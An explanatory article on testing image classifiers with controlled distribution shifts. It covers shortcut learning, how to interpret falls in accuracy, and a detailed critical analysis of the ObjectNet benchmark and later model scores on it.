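# Controlled distribution shifts in computer vision: testing image recognition by changing background, texture, viewpoint or material

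## What a controlled shift is and what a fall in accuracy can show

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever". A controlled distribution shift tests the classifier by changing one property of the pictures, such as the background or camera angle, while keeping the object's category the same, and measuring how far accuracy falls. This helps show whether the classifier relies on the object or on something that usually accompanies it.

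### Classifiers and their usual test

Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. The standard version has 1,000 categories. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are secret, so researchers report results on the validation images. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer is correct.

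Four families of model come up repeatedly. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies learned filters to small regions of the image and combines the results layer by layer to produce an answer. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, is often tested. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels each, and combines information from all of them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and can classify a picture by choosing the best match from a list of category names. A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a language model, takes a picture and a text prompt, and answers in text.

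In the usual test, the training and test images come from the same source and are split at random. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A distribution shift is any difference between the training images and the test images. In a controlled shift, the tester chooses which properties differ and tries to keep the rest fixed.

### Spurious cues and shortcuts

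A good i.i.d. score does not show how the classifier reached its answers. It may have relied on a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the category in the training images but does not define it. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a highway in the background of car images; the classifier should use the body of the car instead.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. images but fails when conditions change. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two categories equally well. The network did very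 well on new images with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted the category, so it had learned position.

More i.i.d. images would not have helped, because all three rules give the right answer on them. No single change would catch every shortcut either. Random sizes, for example, would have exposed a pixel-counting rule but not a position rule. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it is likely to learn. A CNN could not easily have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

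Photographs contain the same kind of regularity. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People decide that grass should not count, since nothing in the photographs marks the animal as the object to recognise and the grass as background. People also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but their performance drops much less than the networks' when those surroundings are missing.

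Researchers worried about such regularities before today's networks existed. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, while guessing would have been right 8% of the time. With cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it reached 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in one collection, and ImageNet had many racing cars. Torralba and Efros then trained "car" classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking true cars above other images, fell from 53.4% on the training collection to 27.5% on the others. They suspected the differences came from which images the collectors chose, how photographers framed them, how annotators separated categories, and which images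 each collection used as examples of "not a car". However, a "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on the other collections, probably because some of them were easier. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test of identifying a picture's collection with far larger and more diverse collections, reasoning that more capable models may exploit any remaining bias more fully.

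When two image collections differ in many ways at once, a fall in accuracy does not reveal the cause. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) showed the value of controlling the variation in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* They built a deliberately crude model of the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, with no mechanism for coping with changes of position, size or pose. On Caltech101, a popular photograph collection where guessing gives less than 1%, it scored 61% with 15 training examples per category and 67% with 30, as good as or better than the leading systems. They then rendered cars and planes from 3D models and increased the variation in position, size and pose step by step. The task should have been easier with only two categories, but accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Using far more training images raised accuracy by only a few points. This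 was a controlled benchmark rather than a shift, since the training images contained the same variation as the test images. It still showed that a model can score well on photographs without being able to recognise objects when their position, size and pose vary widely.

### A formal definition

An image can be written as

x = g(y, z₁, …, zₖ, e)

where y is the category and z₁ to zₖ are factors, meaning properties that can vary without changing the category: background, viewpoint, texture, material, lighting. The term e covers everything else, such as the particular object and the noise of the camera, and g is the process that turns all of this into a picture. In the training data some factors go with the category, so that p(z | y) differs from p(z). A controlled test takes one such factor, draws it independently of y, leaves g and the other factors as they were, and reports the change in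 accuracy.

The closest published counterpart comes from Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They treat the category as one attribute among several and assume that a single image-making process serves both training and testing. Only the frequencies of the attributes change. Their running example is a set of coloured ellipses, hearts and squares, with shape as the category, and they distinguish three ways in which training can differ from a test where all combinations are equally common:

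- Spurious correlation: colour goes with shape in training.
- Low-data drift: some colour is rare in training, whatever the shape.
- Unseen data shift: some colour never occurs in training.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same definitions. It illustrates the first with an extreme case in which every square is red, every ellipse is yellow and every heart is blue, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the task is to classify shape or colour.

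Real tests often mix these cases. A photograph of a cow on a beach breaks the usual correlation between cows and their backgrounds, but beaches themselves are common in photographs. Few objects of any category appear from directly below in the training images. If accuracy falls on chairs seen from that angle, the cause may be a lack of such training images rather than the model's use of viewpoint as a clue to the category.

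### A worked example

Take two categories, cows and camels, in equal numbers. The background (grass or sand) agrees with the category in 95% of the training images. A rule based on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time. Suppose a model uses shape on 60% of images and background on the other 40%, with no connection between which cue it uses and whether that cue happens to be right. On an ordinary test it scores

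0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92.

Now the tester draws the backgrounds at random. The background rule is then right half the time, and the score becomes

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74.

The fall in accuracy equals s × (a − 0.5), where s is the share of images on which the model uses the background and a is the share of ordinary images in which background and category agree. Here that is 0.4 × 0.45, or 18 percentage points. A tester who knows a can calculate s from the fall, provided nothing else about the images has changed.

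| Model | Ordinary test | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape on every image | 90% | 90% |
| Shape on 60%, background on 40% | 92% | 74% |
| Background on every image | 95% | 50% |

If the purpose is to recognise animals wherever they stand, the ordinary test ranks the three models in the reverse of the correct order. The formula also shows that the fall depends on the data as well as the model. If background and category had agreed in only 70% of ordinary images, the same 40% use of background would have lowered accuracy by 8 points.

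### Three explanations of a fall

The model that uses only shape can also lose 18 points, without relying on any spurious cue. If blurring makes the outline unreadable in 45% of the images, the model can only guess on those, and its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.72.

A fall in accuracy therefore has at least three possible explanations. First, the model may have relied on the factor that the tester changed, as with the cows and camels. Second, the change may have removed information that any observer would need, as the blur did. Third, the images may still contain everything needed to name the object but have statistics unlike anything in training, because of a pasted edge, an odd grain of noise, or an unnatural combination such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In terms of the formula, this third explanation means that the tester meant to change one z but also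 changed g, or moved z to values that training hardly covered.

According to Mucsányi and colleagues, if altering a suspected spurious cue makes performance drop significantly, the model is biased towards that cue. They note that this test works only if the tester can change one cue without disturbing the others, and much of the dispute over particular tests is about whether that condition holds. They also describe the reverse test, which removes the cue that should matter. A model that still names the animal correctly after the animal has been removed from the image must be using something else. That result is harder to attribute to other causes, since neither lost information nor unusual image statistics would keep accuracy up.

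Several comparisons help to separate the explanations, and the most common is with people. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, reasoned that if people and networks do equally badly on distorted images, the images may be inherently hard to recognise. They found that people did much better than networks under blur and noise. However, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, reported that people and networks mostly have difficulty with the same kinds of variation. A fall in accuracy that closely follows human difficulty is weak evidence of a shortcut.

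Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with CNNs in the laboratory, using 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of distortion. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Three CNNs trained on ordinary photographs matched people on greyscale pictures but did worse on nearly everything else, by a wide margin for noise and blur. The researchers then trained new networks on the distorted images. Each did better than the human observers on the distortion it was trained on, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects. But this skill hardly carried over to other distortions. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored between 11% and 14% on that type, where guessing gives about 6% and a network trained on it exceeds 70%. The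 missing noise looks much like another type that was included in training. Noise had not been associated with any category, so the networks cannot have been using it as a cue. Unfamiliar image statistics are the better explanation for the low scores, although noise may also have hidden some fine detail the networks depended on.

This experiment also shows that people's success at recognizing a picture proves it contains enough information, but their failure doesn't prove the information is missing, because a trained network can sometimes extract it. Retraining can also show that the information is still there, but not always why the original model failed. A model retrained on random backgrounds will stop using backgrounds, so its recovery doesn't show whether the original model relied on backgrounds or was unfamiliar with the new images.

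To separate the effect of the changed factor from the effect of editing the images, a tester needs control images that go through the same processing while the factor keeps its usual value. In a test of backgrounds, for example, the control images could show each cow cut out and pasted onto a different patch of grass. Suppose the model scores 92% on the original photographs, 88% on cows pasted onto their usual kind of background and 70% on cows pasted onto random backgrounds. Pasting then accounts for 4 points of the 22-point drop, and the change of background accounts for the other 18.

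Processing alone can lower accuracy substantially. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses test pictures made with an image generator. Before any shift was introduced, a ResNet-50 scored 68% on the generator's ordinary output and 74% after the generator was adapted to imitate ImageNet. Anyone who compared shifted pictures from the unadapted generator with real photographs would have blamed the shift for that difference. *CNS-Bench* pairs each shifted picture with an unshifted one made from the same random starting point.

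Another comparison applies the same change at several strengths. At a mild strength, where people still do nearly as well as on clean images, the information needed to recognize the object must be present, so any fall in accuracy is due to the model. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 changes of weather and style, at five strengths each, and found that the ranking of models can change with the strength. One model may fail in any snow and another only when snow buries the object, and a test at a single strength would miss this difference. The researchers also recorded the failure point, the lowest strength at which a model gets a given picture wrong. At strong settings, the generator sometimes loses the object, which makes the label false, so these pictures have to be removed. An automatic filter based on CLIP alone also removed 36% of the valid pictures, many of them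 hard ones, which made the fall in accuracy look smaller than it was. The researchers' own filter removed 12% of the valid pictures.

### Random variation, worst-case search and hard examples

Testers also differ in how they choose the changed images, and this choice can affect the result more than which factor they change. The simplest method is to vary the factor at random and report the average accuracy. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, varies room, rotation and viewpoint in this way.

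Worst-case search tries many values of the factor for each image and counts the image as a failure if any of them produces an error. In the worked example, the search would always find a misleading background for the 40% of images on which the mixed model uses background. Accuracy would be 54%, compared with 74% when the same two backgrounds are assigned at random. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each image, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. This search reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 31%.

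A model can have a low worst-case score even if it rarely makes errors. If it got each random version of an image wrong 5% of the time, independently, it would get all of ten versions right only 60% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would usually be higher, though still below the 95% accuracy on single versions. Testing on random variations estimates how often a model will fail when conditions vary in that way. A worst-case search estimates how many images have at least one variation that makes the model fail, which is what matters to an attacker. The random figure is easier to interpret when testing for reliance on spurious cues, because a search will also find failures unrelated to any cue.

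Hard-example selection starts from a large pool of images and keeps those that chosen models get wrong, without changing any factor. The best-known case is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They gathered photographs for 200 ImageNet categories, discarded every one that their ResNet-50 models got right, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the filter, 1,452 after a step that limited repeated kinds of error, and 80 at the end. DenseNet-121, a different CNN that was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal images of those categories. The researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

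Human accuracy on the filtered images makes it very unlikely that they lack the information needed for recognition, and the failure of a model that was not used in the filtering shows that models share weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the filter removes images that a model can solve with simple spurious cues. It also removes many other images, and the worked example shows how misleading the results can be. Suppose the filter keeps only the ordinary images that the mixed model gets wrong, which are 8% of the total. Three quarters of these errors came from the shape rule. A model that uses only that rule, and never the background, would therefore score 22.5% on the selected images, down from 90% on the full set.

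A selected test also depends on the model used to select its examples. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a related filter on language data and found that, for two of the four datasets, a stronger filtering model left fewer examples in the test. The field as a whole also selects its tests, though less strongly. In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, because time is limited and easy tests teach little. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the well-known tests a poor sample of the changes a classifier could meet, and they probably make models look more fragile than they are.

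### Absolute and relative falls

A fall in accuracy can be reported in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. A model that goes from 92% to 74% has lost 18 percentage points, or about 20% of its original accuracy. Torralba and Efros reported a relative drop of 48% for "car", which is 26 percentage points. Dünkel and colleagues also define robustness by the relative fall.

Whether the fall is measured in points or as a share of the original accuracy can change which model appears to lose more. A model that falls from 90% to 72% loses more points than one that falls from 50% to 38%, but a smaller share of its original accuracy (20% against 24%). When there are few categories, the accuracy expected from guessing also matters. With two categories, a model that has learned nothing still gets 50%, so the mixed model in the worked example started 42 points above guessing and lost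 18 of those points, or 43%. With 1,000 categories, guessing gives only 0.1% accuracy, so subtracting it makes little difference.

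## ObjectNet: household objects photographed in random rooms, poses and viewpoints

ObjectNet is a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes. A computer randomly picked the room, the object's pose and the camera angle for each photograph, so a kettle may lie on its side in a bedroom. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues explain in *ObjectNet* (2019) that they used this procedure because most image collections consist of pictures people chose to share online. Such pictures tend to show objects in their usual places and from their usual angles, so a classifier can come to depend on both.

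### How workers took the photographs

The researchers listed 420 common household objects and dropped 107 of them, leaving 313 categories. Of the dropped objects, 52 were too rare, and others were hard to move (such as beds), dangerous, private or alive. Some had names that people understood differently, such as "armband".

The photographers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each photograph took about a minute and a half:

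1. The worker saw ten object names and chose one that was at hand, or asked for ten more. Names with few photographs so far came up more often, which kept the categories roughly equal in size, at about 160 images each.
2. The worker moved to a phone and read a description of one to four words. Except for rough sketches of forks and spoons, the researchers showed no pictures of the object, because workers might then have looked for one that resembled the picture.
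3. The phone displayed a rectangular prism with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the prism from the object's usual pose to the required one, and another showed where to hold the camera.
4. The worker took the object to the assigned room, posed it, and lined it up with the prism, which stayed on the screen over the camera's view.
5. The worker confirmed that the picture showed the right object and was not too blurry.

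ObjectNet used four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side) and 50 rotations spread over a sphere. This makes 600 combinations, but each category has only about 160 images, so most combinations never occur in a given category. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees.

Workers sent in 95,824 images, 5,982 people in total. The researchers checked each image by hand and removed about 48%. In 23% of the images, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. Offices where many workers shared the same backgrounds supplied 20%, and about 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some images had several of these faults. The researchers rejected only images that clearly broke the rules, to avoid removing ones that were merely hard to recognise.

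Some properties still depended on the object's category despite the random instructions. Barbu and colleagues point out that some objects are difficult to rotate, workers held some kinds of object more often than others, and certain categories have typical colours. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, noted that objects in odd rotations sometimes look unnaturally placed, and that the collection did not control clutter or how much of the object is hidden.

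ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting a model's parameters on its images. Barbu and colleagues wanted to avoid the subtle similarities that arise when training and test images come from the same collection effort. They also gave each image a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove before running a model. The border makes ObjectNet images easy to spot if they end up in training data. Researchers had already found this kind of overlap between ImageNet and a popular set of bird photographs.

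### The drop in accuracy

Of the 313 categories, 113 also exist in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet can name them without further training. Barbu and colleagues tested six such networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 Large (2018). Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. The drop was about as large when they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores did not narrow over those six years.

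ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. It recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

People did far better than the networks. In a small pilot study, seven annotators were right about 95% of the time when asked which objects were present in a scene. They mostly failed on unusual specimens and on viewpoints that hid an object's shape. Their task was easier in one respect, because they could name several objects, while top-1 accuracy allows a network only one answer.

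Barbu and colleagues also made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the features from the rest of the network into a choice of category.

| Training images per category | 113 shared categories | All 313 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

An earlier survey had found that eight training images per category raised accuracy by about 37 points on eleven other image collections. Barbu and colleagues took the smaller gains on ObjectNet as evidence that the difficulty comes from the random rooms, rotations and viewpoints, rather than from a quirk of the images that a network could quickly learn.

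That comparison is uneven for the 113 shared categories. The survey's gains seem to start from networks trained on one image per category, while ResNet-152 had already learned these categories from ImageNet and had less room to improve. The result for all 313 categories is more informative, since 31% is low for a network given 64 examples of each object.

Retraining the last layer changes only how a network combines its existing features, so the rise from 29% to 50% suggests that those features already held useful information that the original last layer did not use. If the original network had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories and the retrained one among only 113, part of the rise may simply reflect the smaller number of wrong options. As with any retraining, the gain does not show why the original network failed.

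### How much rooms, rotations and viewpoints matter

Because each image is labelled with its room, rotation and viewpoint, Barbu and colleagues could examine the effect of each factor. For each of the 113 shared categories, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across categories. Average accuracy was 15 points higher in the best-ranked rooms than in the worst. The same method gave a gap of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the three factors explain much of the drop, and reported that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level when only the better conditions are kept.

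Ranking rooms within each category is useful because a toaster may be easiest to recognise in a kitchen and a pillow in a bedroom, and averaging by room over all categories would hide both effects. But ranking produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. If four people each toss a coin 40 times, one of them will get the most heads by luck. Averaging the winners of a hundred such groups will not remove the gap, because each winner was picked for having the most heads.

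A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. With about 160 images per category there are about 40 for each room. If a network is right 30% of the time in every room, the accuracy measured in one room has a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 percentage points. For four independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected difference between the highest and lowest is 2.06 standard deviations. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of 2.06 × 7.2, or about 15 points, which is the gap that Barbu and colleagues reported for background. For three viewpoints there are about 53 images each, and the expected difference is 1.69 standard deviations.

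| Factor | Settings | Images per setting | Standard deviation | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4 | 40 | 7.2 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 53 | 6.3 points | 11 points | 15 points |

The calculation assumes equal numbers of images in each setting, independent errors, and 30% accuracy for every category. The last assumption is false, given the plungers and French presses. Measured accuracy varies less by chance in categories where accuracy is very low or very high. At 5% accuracy, the standard deviation is 3.4 points and the expected gap between rooms is 7 points. If category accuracies had a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap due to chance would be about 13 points. Unequal numbers of images would increase that gap.

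The measured gap is also smaller than the sum of the chance gap and the real gap. If the four rooms truly differed with a standard deviation of 3 points, which means a real gap of about 6 between best and worst, the expected measured gap would be 2.06 × √(7.2² + 3²), or about 16 points. That is only about one point more than chance alone would produce. The reported 15 points for background are therefore compatible with no real effect, and also with a real gap of around 7 points if the chance gap is nearer 13. For viewpoint, the measured gap is 15 points where chance predicts 11, which suggests a real gap of roughly 11 points.

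Rotation is harder to judge. With 50 rotations, each category has only about three images per rotation. In most categories, some rotation would score 100% by luck and many would score zero, so chance alone would produce a gap far larger than the 20 points reported. Barbu and colleagues presumably grouped the rotations, and the size of the chance effect depends on how they did so. They warn that some rotations are missing for some objects and that the lower-ranked groups contain few images.

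One could easily separate chance from real effects with the same data by shuffling the room labels within each category and repeating the ranking. Any remaining gap would be due to chance. Another way would be to pick the best and worst rooms using half of the images and measure the gap on the other half. Comparing the rooms by name, without ranking them, would give about 4,600 images per room and a standard deviation below one point, but it would miss effects that differ between categories.

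The claim that accuracy recovers in the better conditions has the same weakness if accuracy was measured on the same images used to choose those conditions. The ordinary ObjectNet score is also an average over all conditions, so moving to the best ones recovers only about half of each best-to-worst gap. For gaps of 15, 20 and 15 points, that is 25 points in total, well short of the drop of 40 to 45, even if the effects add up and none of them is due to chance. One NeurIPS reviewer took this part of the paper as showing that some other variable, such as lighting, was not the main cause of the drop, but the evidence does not support that conclusion.

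ImageNet and ObjectNet also differ in many other ways. Workers took the ObjectNet pictures with phones, often in indoor light, and photographed whatever objects they happened to own. The framing and the amount of clutter were different, and some objects were held in a hand. Within ObjectNet, random assignment spreads these differences about evenly over the rooms and viewpoints, so a properly computed accuracy gap between rooms would measure the effect of the room and whatever comes with it. A comparison between ImageNet and ObjectNet doesn't control for these differences. In the notation of the previous section, Barbu and colleagues drew three of the factors independently of the category, but the remaining factors and the image-making process g changed as well.

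### Whole scenes and cropped objects

Framing and clutter affected the results considerably. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had given whole scenes to networks built to name a single object. ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, whereas an ObjectNet picture may show a banana on a crowded kitchen counter. A network that outputs "toaster" may be correctly naming another object in the picture. Barbu and colleagues, however, described ObjectNet as easy in this respect, with objects near the centre, rarely hidden, and often without much clutter.

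Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images in the 113 shared categories and ran six networks on the boxes alone. He published the fuller analysis in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). Accuracy on the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than the whole-image figures that Barbu and colleagues had published. Borji's whole-image figures were lower, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each image, a common way to gain accuracy. Compared with these lower figures, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

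The gain of 20 to 30 points is the better measure of cropping's effect, since nothing else in the procedure changed. Borji still agreed that ObjectNet is hard. If cropping added 30 points to the best published results, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap may be larger than that, because cropping might help less when the starting procedure is stronger.

However, cropping also removes competing objects, makes the target larger in the network's input, and cuts away most of the room, and any of these changes could explain an improvement. ObjectNet deliberately varies the room, so a network that relied heavily on backgrounds would also improve with most of the background removed. To separate these causes, one would have to change the background while keeping the object's size and position fixed, as tests with swapped backgrounds do.

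Borji also ran a smaller experiment that bears on whether clutter is hard in itself or only unfamiliar. He adapted three copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to ten categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects outlined by annotators. The copy trained and tested on whole scenes scored 66.9%, the one on boxed objects 78%, and the one on outlined objects against a dark background 80.3%. Because each copy was tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on, unfamiliarity cannot account for the 11-point gap between scenes and boxes. The 2-point gap between boxes and outlines could be chance, since there were only 300 test images.

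Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, also examined framing, by resizing each image to 36 scales and cropping it at nine positions, for 324 versions in total. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50 did best with centre crops, which beat the worst position by about 23 points. The gap was 1 to 5 points on most of the other collections they examined. They attributed ObjectNet's larger gap to the tall, narrow shape of phone pictures. Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network they tested, but not that of CLIP, which seems to need some surroundings to name an object.

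They also counted how many images a model could classify correctly in at least one version, which is the reverse of a worst-case search. ResNet-50 went from 36% with the standard crop to 70% with the best of 36 crops and 77% with the best of 324. These figures overstate a model's accuracy, since the search uses the correct answer to choose the crop. With 36 attempts and 113 categories, pure guessing would reach 32%. But 70% is well above that, so ResNet-50 can recognise many of the objects it normally misses if they are shown at a suitable size and position. Some of its failures on ObjectNet therefore have little to do with rooms or poses.

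Object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it, also do worse on ObjectNet. This suggests that the errors aren't only due to using single-object classifiers on these scenes. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two COCO-trained detectors on 5,875 ObjectNet images from 29 shared categories. Average precision, which rewards both correct names and well-placed boxes, fell from 51.2 to 23.9 for EfficientDet and from 49.1 to 20.3 for DetectoRS.

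Nearly all the ObjectNet objects count as large by COCO's standards, and large objects are normally the easiest to detect. On large objects alone, EfficientDet fell from 64.8 to 24.7, so the overall figures understate the drop. But each ObjectNet image has a box for only one object, so a detector that correctly finds a second cup on the table may be marked wrong for it, which exaggerates the drop. The COCO figures also cover 80 categories, not just the 29. With those reservations, the result makes it unlikely that the original drop came only from testing classifiers on a task suited to detectors.

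### How long people need to recognise the objects

ObjectNet could also be hard because its pictures lack information that anyone would need to recognize the objects. While drawing the boxes, Borji found a fan blurred by its own motion, a hammer in shadow, and a pet food container identifiable only by reading its label. He also found wrong labels, including those for a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and categories that even people confuse, such as padlocks and combination locks. He concluded that many of the images are difficult for people too.

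In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, including several members of the ObjectNet team, tested how well people recognize objects after different viewing times. They took 2,500 images from ObjectNet and 2,500 from ImageNet, spread evenly over 50 shared categories, and cropped them around the object. Online participants saw a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image followed immediately to stop them from processing the picture further. They then chose one of 50 category names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. After removing 229 pictures because of wrong annotations, bad crops or repeat participants, the researchers had 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images.

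An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the participants named the object. Images that people recognised after a brief flash tended to show typical examples of a category. Those that needed longer had odd lighting, partly hidden objects or unusual examples. ObjectNet and ImageNet had almost the same mix of easy and hard images, with nearly 90% easy in each.

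In a laboratory version with 12 participants and 200 of the images, accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100%, about 10 points higher than online. The researchers attributed the difference to distraction at home. These images, at least, must therefore contain enough information for a person to recognize the objects, and few can be wrongly labeled. Borji's difficult examples are real but probably a small share of the whole. The test was easier than the one given to the networks, though, because Mayo and colleagues had picked 50 categories that are easy to tell apart and cropping had removed the clutter.

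For most families of network, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was larger for pictures that people needed more time to recognise. Larger versions of a network improved mainly on the pictures that are easy for people, except for CLIP models, which improved on easy and hard pictures alike. People showed no gap between the two collections at any difficulty. This is the strongest evidence that the drop comes from the networks. People did not need longer to name ObjectNet's objects, as they should have if those objects were inherently harder to recognise than ImageNet's.

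Some pictures are hard for both people and networks. The pictures that people need to view longest are also the ones that a ResNet-50 learns late in training, classifies only in its later layers, and gets wrong after very small changes to the pixels. Together, those three measures correctly predicted whether a picture needed a short, medium or long viewing time in 47.7% of cases, which leaves most of what makes a picture hard for people unexplained.

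None of this shows whether the networks relied on usual backgrounds or lacked training pictures from unusual angles.

### Scores since 2019

Newer models score much higher, but published figures come from two versions of the test. The usual version covers only the 113 categories shared with ImageNet. The full version adds 200 categories that are not in ImageNet, for a total of 313, so a model has more names to choose from. CLIP and the later models in the table can be tested on either version because they choose from whatever names they are given. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model receives no labelled examples for the task.

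| Model | 113 categories | 313 categories | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.2% | – | Taesiri and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 29% | – | Barbu and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | – | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | – | Taesiri and colleagues |
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% | *Perception Encoder* (2025) |
| CoCa | 82.7% | – | *Perception Encoder* |
| LiT-22B | 87.6% | – | *Perception Encoder* |
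| SigLIP2-g-opt | 88.0% | 78.1% | *Perception Encoder* |
| PE-core G | 88.2% | 79.0% | *Perception Encoder* |

Small differences between rows from different papers mean little. ResNet-50 scores higher here than the larger ResNet-152, presumably because the two groups prepared the images differently or used different trained versions of the networks. The rise from around 30% to almost 90% is far too large for such differences in method to explain.

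PE-core G, the largest model introduced in *Perception Encoder*, scored 88% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet. These scores are not directly comparable, because ImageNet requires a choice among 1,000 categories, whereas Barbu and colleagues compared the two collections on the same 113. Even so, the model's drop on the shared categories cannot be anywhere near 40 points, since even a perfect ImageNet score would be only 12 points higher than its ObjectNet score.

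Model size made a larger difference on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The smallest PE-core model, with about 0.1 billion parameters in its image encoder, scored 71.9% on the 113 categories, and the largest, with 1.9 billion, scored 16 points more. On ImageNet the same increase in size added 7 points. The smaller models learned partly by imitating the largest one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest model's ObjectNet score from 87.1% to 88.2%, while its ImageNet score rose by only 0.2 points. *Perception Encoder* attributes the improvement to the close match between the videos and their captions. Videos also tend to show an object from changing angles, which may have helped.

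The overall rise may have happened because newer models rely less on usual backgrounds and poses. It may also be that their training data, which run to billions of images, include so many phone pictures, untidy rooms and odd angles that ObjectNet is hardly a shift for them any more. Taesiri and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind for CLIP, because they expect its training data to contain a much wider variety of poses and styles than ImageNet. The scores don't show which explanation is right, since a model trained on enough pictures of kettles in bedrooms would do well in either case. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants a classifier that works in people's homes.

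The full version leaves more room for improvement. PE-core G scores 9 points lower on all 313 categories than on the 113-category version, and InternVL-C scores 13 points lower. *Perception Encoder* argues that the 113-category version favours models that are especially good at ImageNet's categories, and that the full set is a fairer test of general ability. PE-core G's lead over InternVL-C grows from 7.6 points on the smaller version to 11.8 on the full one. However, some of the extra difficulty comes from the category names more than from vision. The full list contains both "dishrag or hand towel" and "bath towel", and a picture of a towel on a floor may not show which one it is.

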